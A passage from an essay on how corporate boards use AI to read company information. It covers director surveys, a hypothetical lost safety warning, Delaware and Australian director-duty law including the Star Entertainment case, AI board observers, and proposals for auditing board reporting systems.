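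Stopping one job is also much easier than slowing a whole company. Anthropic supports a slowdown. White reports that Amodei has called for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, so that humans stay involved, and that the company has begun taking voluntary steps in that direction. But Mowshowitz concludes from the stock market filing that Anthropic will accept the embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and wants the other measures to apply across the industry. Its leaders could slow its research tomorrow, but they expect that competitors would then overtake it.

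## Boards that read the company through AI

A company's board can overrule its chief executive and can usually dismiss them. But boards get nearly all their information from the managers they oversee, as DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz of the accounting firm PwC point out in *Using AI in the Boardroom*. They think AI could make directors less dependent on managers by helping directors compare what they are told with other data. It could also make things worse if managers use AI to write the board's papers and directors use AI to avoid reading them.

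### Why a chief executive may tell the board less

A board could ask its chief executive for more information, but *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) explains why a demanding board may get less. In the paper's model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The company has to choose a project, and sometimes only the chief executive knows which group of projects is worth examining. If the board learns this too, it can work out the best project in the group and impose it or, if it can't impose it, advise the chief executive.

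The chief executive wants a slightly different project from the one shareholders want, and also enjoys being in control. Let V be the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and v the uncertainty that remains after good advice. Let b be the value of staying in control, and p the amount by which sharing information raises the chance that the board takes over. The chief executive shares the information if

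(V − v) + pv ≥ pb.

The first term is the gain from better advice. The second is the gain from having an informed board make the choice if it takes over. The right-hand side is the expected loss of control. If V is 10, v is 4 and b is 34, in arbitrary units, the chief executive shares information only if doing so raises the board's chance of taking over by 20 percentage points or less. Independent directors find it easier to impose their choice, so p is higher for them and the chief executive may tell them nothing.

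Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that the chief executive will share information with. But a chief executive who values control very highly will share it only with a very weak board, and shareholders may then prefer an independent board that is told less.

The model describes boards without AI, but it suggests that an AI tool's effect depends on what the tool can read. A tool that only helps directors understand the chief executive's papers can't find what the chief executive left out. If it makes directors more likely to interfere, it may lead the chief executive to leave out more. If the tool can read the company's own records, the chief executive's silence does less harm.

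### Surveys of directors

Three surveys from 2026 give different impressions of how many directors use AI, and companies that sell software or advice to boards helped produce all three. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey run with the research arm of Diligent, which sells board software. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) worked on *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* with Orgbrain, whose board software drafts minutes with AI. Deloitte, which advises boards, produced *Board use of AI* (2026) with the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and lawyers.

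| Survey | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months |
| Lang and colleagues | 777 board members in Norway | 73% used AI in board work or had experimented with it |
| Deloitte | Governance staff at public companies | 71% did not know whether directors had used AI for meetings |

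These results are compatible because directors know which AI tools they use, while a company secretary may see only the tools the company provides. In Deloitte's survey, 47% of public companies did not expressly support using AI for board work, which gives directors a reason not to mention that they use it. Forty-nine percent of the American directors had heard of board members using consumer tools.

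The surveys of directors probably overstate use. The Norwegian survey went to about 70,000 people, but only about 1% gave usable answers, and 57% of those respondents used AI daily. Lang and colleagues call their figures an upper bound. Both surveys also count directors who have tried a chatbot once as users. In PwC's 2025 survey, which used a stricter measure, 35% of directors said their boards had made AI part of their oversight.

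Far fewer directors use AI to summarise board papers than use it at all. About 30% of the American directors had done so, compared with 40% of AI users in Norway, or about 28% of everyone there who answered the question about use. The two surveys agree more closely on summarising than on overall use. Summarising also matters more here, because a summary affects what a director knows about the company.

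Few boards have rules for this. Of the American directors, 54% said their company had no guidance on directors' use of AI, and 6% said the board had its own formal policy. Morrison, in *AI*, adds that a company-wide policy covered 24% and an informal policy covered 15%. In Norway, 53% said AI had never been on the board's agenda.

### How a warning gets lost on the way to the board

Information can be missing before anyone writes a board paper. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a company whose board approved a safety plan based on surveys of employees but not contractors. Incidents fell among employees but rose at the contractors' sites.

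Suppose a contractor reports that a crane nearly dropped its load. Management's AI drafts a board paper from 400 such reports and may count this one among the "minor incidents". An executive then edits the draft and may cut any mention of the crane because the repair is already under way.

Executives can remove a warning without AI. Paula Martin was the general counsel of Star Entertainment, an Australian casino company. Its largest "junket" customer, Suncity, brought in gamblers. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* reports that Martin removed information about Suncity from a board paper that a member of her team had drafted.

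If the crane is not edited out, it becomes one line in the board pack. Board Intelligence's *Section 172 in the age of AI* puts the average pack at 220 pages, up 27% since 2019, though Board Intelligence sells software for dealing with long packs. A director's AI then condenses the pack to two pages, often dropping qualifications, as a model did when Lee and colleagues had it summarise company filings.

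To see which of these steps matters most, suppose the warning has an 80% chance of getting through each one: the contractor records it, management's AI includes it, the executive leaves it in, and the director's AI keeps it. Suppose also that an AI tool searching the original records would find it 80% of the time.

| What the director uses | Chance of learning about the crane |
| --- | --- |
| One AI summary of the board pack | 41% |
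| Two independent AI summaries of the pack | 49% |
| The whole pack, read with perfect attention | 51% |
| An AI search of the original records | 64% |
| One summary of the pack and a search of the records | 72% |

The percentages are invented, and finding one report among thousands may be harder than finding one line in a pack. But a director who reads every page of the pack still can't recover what managers removed earlier. Executives are most likely to cut the most embarrassing facts, so the pack is a worse source for those.

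A director's tool can expose some gaps even without the records. DeNicola and colleagues suggest using AI to compare managers' figures with public data about competitors, and to track the company's performance through its old board papers. If six quarterly packs report the number of overdue crane repairs and the seventh doesn't, software can detect the omission more easily than a director who last saw the figure three months ago. The director can then ask why the figure is missing.

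Asking AI to confirm a decision is less useful. INSEAD Knowledge describes a Finnish chair who had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy retreat and felt more confident when its recommendations matched the board's. If the model mainly had the board's account of the retreat, its agreement was weak evidence that the board was right. A similar exercise was more useful to a Dutch chair. Claude supported three of the board's four conclusions, and the directors went back and debated the fourth.

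Directors also need someone to tell when they find a discrepancy. DeNicola and colleagues propose a designated contact in management, with rules on when to involve the board's chair. Most discrepancies probably have innocent explanations that a manager can supply quickly. But Martin was Star's general counsel, company secretary, and chief legal and risk officer, so a director with a question about Suncity might well have been sent to her. Serious discrepancies should therefore go to the chair first.

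### Delaware asks for a good-faith effort

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts largely determine what their boards are legally expected to know. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark* explains that, under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company and reporting to the board. They must also respond to the system's warnings.

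In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for managers to report on it.

A board that gets its safety reports through AI would at least have a reporting system. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that directors must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise the AI, though they don't have to understand how it works internally. Validating and supervising it may be difficult because companies often can't tell which inputs determined an AI system's output, as Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis note in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026).

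Directors are rarely liable if they made an effort. On 13 August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against the company's directors over a door plug that blew out of a Boeing plane in January 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) notes that Boeing's board had created a safety committee after two earlier crashes. Shareholders must allege facts showing bad faith, such as a "conscious disregard" of duty, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

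By that standard, directors who honestly set up an AI reporting system will probably not be liable if it misses a serious hazard. The law gives them much more reason to have a system than to find out what it misses. It may even discourage testing, because a board that never tests its system knows of fewer risks, and Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) warns that a board which consciously disregards known AI risks may be failing to act in good faith.

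Another Delaware rule, section 141(e), protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. An analysis published by Mondaq argues that AI doesn't fit this list, because the law assumes directors are relying on a person who can exercise professional judgement and take responsibility. Directors would have to rely on the people who use the AI and check its output.

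Section 141(e) also covers reliance on the company's own records. A director who follows a link from an AI summary to an incident report and reads it is relying on a record as well as on the AI. Courts may not accept this argument, but it is another reason to want summaries that link to their sources.

### Australia expects directors to read

Under Australian law, directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others but must read and understand them, and ask questions where necessary. The Federal Court held this in the Centro case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), after the directors of a property group approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term.

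The same court applied these principles to Star in March 2026. Star had let customers gamble with China UnionPay cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and had made misleading statements to its bank about this. The court found that Martin and the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had breached their duties, partly by not telling the board about those statements. It cleared the non-executive directors, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), an announcement by ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator. The court later fined Bekier A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) gives the full orders.

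Star's directors had argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when important papers arrived only minutes beforehand. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Justice Michael Lee criticized this argument because a board can control the information it receives. He suggested that "principled and transparent" use of new technology could help with the overload.

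The judge found "nothing objectionable" in using AI to help with board materials, according to the Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026), a guide for directors in New Zealand. But Bell Gully's *Directors’ duties* reports that he didn't consider AI summaries a substitute for careful reading. He also thought boards should adopt policies on AI instead of tolerating informal use. These remarks are guidance and not a ruling, because the case didn't depend on anybody's use of AI.

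Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discussed the legal position in a lecture that May, *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell 2026). He explained that Australian directors can generally rely on managers without checking, unless they know, or should know, of facts that make this unreasonable. It therefore matters at what stage the crane was left out. If an executive cut it from the paper, the directors may have had no reason to be suspicious. If it was on page 140 and a director's own chatbot omitted it, the director will find it much harder to say that they couldn't have known.

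Australian law also presumes that a director acts reasonably in relying on advice from employees, professional advisers and fellow directors, if the director has assessed the advice independently. Bell doubts that this covers a chatbot, which is none of these. If a manager used AI to prepare the advice, the director may need grounds for believing that the manager uses AI competently. A director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation is also unlikely to have the protection the law gives to business judgements, because it requires directors to reason for themselves.

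Some legal scholars see the opposite danger: if AI can find important facts easily, courts may one day ask why a board didn't use it. Bell thinks requiring directors to consult every possible source would go too far, and that they should ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. I think that is the better test, but a board that could have searched its own safety records in ten minutes and didn't may find it increasingly hard to pass.

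### AI systems on the board

A few companies have given AI a place on the board. International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, made a system called Aiden Insight a board observer in 2024. Aiden analyses discussions in real time. It has no vote, but INSEAD Knowledge reports that the minutes record its contributions. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board.

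A vote may give an AI less influence than it seems to. On a board of nine that decides by majority, one vote changes the result only when the other eight are evenly split. An AI observer without a vote can have more influence if directors are reluctant to contradict it. Once the minutes record that Aiden warned against an acquisition, a director who supports the deal has to consider how that support would look if the deal failed.

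An earlier case shows that an algorithm's formal role on a board may matter little. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board. INSEAD Knowledge says Vital had full voting power on investments, while Bell says it was an observer without a vote. Bell also quotes the firm's managing director as saying that the board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions "without corroboration by Vital". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that agreement gave the algorithm real authority to block investments, with or without a vote. The people who chose its data and criteria shared that authority.

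In Australia, a director must be a person aged 18 or over, so an AI can only advise a board. In 2024, the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed a ChatGPT-based adviser called Alice Ing and claimed in a press release that it had an IQ of 155. Bell is unimpressed by such claims.

It is hard to tell whether any of these systems has improved a board's decisions. Neither INSEAD Knowledge nor Bell mentions a decision that Aiden changed. INSEAD Knowledge predicts that every board will eventually have an AI member, and INSEAD sells a course on AI for boards. But INSEAD Knowledge also says that current systems can't argue for their recommendations and often avoid contentious debates. Such a director would be little use when the chief executive is wrong.

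Most products on sale have a more modest role. Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, announced in April 2026 that it had deployed an AI tool from Board Intelligence. According to Bell, Lloyds mostly uses it to help executives prepare for board meetings, which may improve their papers but leave directors just as dependent on those papers. Diligent has launched an "AI Board Member" that it says can identify risks and gaps before and during meetings. Customers could test this by leaving facts out of a board paper and checking whether the product detects the omission.

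Bell worries that directors will defer to an AI that sounds confident and stop arguing with each other. A board could reduce this risk by having directors write down their own views before they see the AI's answer. The company would also have a record of how often directors changed their minds after seeing it, and could later check whether the changes were for the better.

Norwegian directors seem to want AI in a supporting role. Lang and colleagues found that 53% were comfortable with AI as decision support but only 13% with AI as a decision-maker. The directors they studied were unusually keen users of AI, so others may be even more reluctant.

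### Giving directors a better check

In the crane example, letting a director's tool search the records helped more than any improvement to the summary. The Star case suggests that this access would matter in practice. Justice Lee wrote in the penalty judgment that governance failures "seldom arise because information is entirely absent" (quoted in AICD's *Star Entertainment Group*). If people inside the company usually have the facts, the board needs a way to get those facts.

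Directors could start with access to incident reports, internal audit findings, complaints and letters from regulators. They don't need unlimited access. The tool could also compare the final version of each board paper with its earlier drafts and list the deletions. Most would be harmless, but at Star such a list might have shown the directors that the information about Suncity had been removed.

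Access also has drawbacks. DeNicola and colleagues warn that directors with more information may start trying to manage the company themselves. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that executives may respond by keeping more from the board, for example by discussing problems over the phone before anyone drafts a paper. If the chief executive's staff decide which records the AI tool can read, they can leave out the same facts they would have left out of the board pack. The chair or the audit committee should approve those settings and any later change to them.

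A second summary is cheaper and easier to arrange. It helps most when it comes from a different vendor's model with a different task, such as listing everything in the pack that contradicts management's recommendation. In the crane example it helped only a little, and the gain could be even smaller in practice because models often overlook the same things.

Managers could help by telling the board whether AI helped to write a paper, how they checked its output, and whether they consider it reliable, as Bell suggests. Sharry and colleagues want directors to be equally open about how they used AI to read the papers. A chair would then know if, for example, six of nine directors had relied on the same summary, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the paper is sound.

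Logs are more controversial. If something goes wrong, a log can show whether the AI dropped a warning that was in the board pack or the warning was never there. But directors' conversations with AI, like Changhan Kim's at Krafton, are generally not legally privileged, according to another analysis published by Mondaq. Directors who know this may stop asking naive questions, which are sometimes the best ones to ask.

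Some vendors of AI tools for boards offer to delete the records. Govenda, for example, advertises that customers can purge meeting transcripts once they have finished with them. In November 2026 the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland published guidance on how boards should manage meeting information, including how long to keep it, according to Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026). A reasonable compromise would be to keep every pack, every AI summary of it and the version of the model that wrote it, and to keep directors' exploratory questions for a shorter, fixed period. The company would have to suspend any deletion once it expected a lawsuit.

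None of this measures how often a board's system fails, so somebody has to test it. Internal auditors could pick serious incidents from the company's records and follow each one through the draft, the final paper and the director's summary. If an incident was missing, they would know whether the AI or an executive had left it out. The sample has to be fairly large. If the system omits 5% of serious warnings, a test of 20 warnings has about a 36% chance of finding no omissions, while a test of 60 has about a 5% chance. The auditors should report to the audit committee, since the chief executive may be responsible for some of the omissions.

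Even this test starts from the records, so it would have missed the contractors nobody surveyed. Many chairs already arrange site visits for their directors, and a director who talks to a crane operator for ten minutes may learn something that isn't in any of the company's systems.
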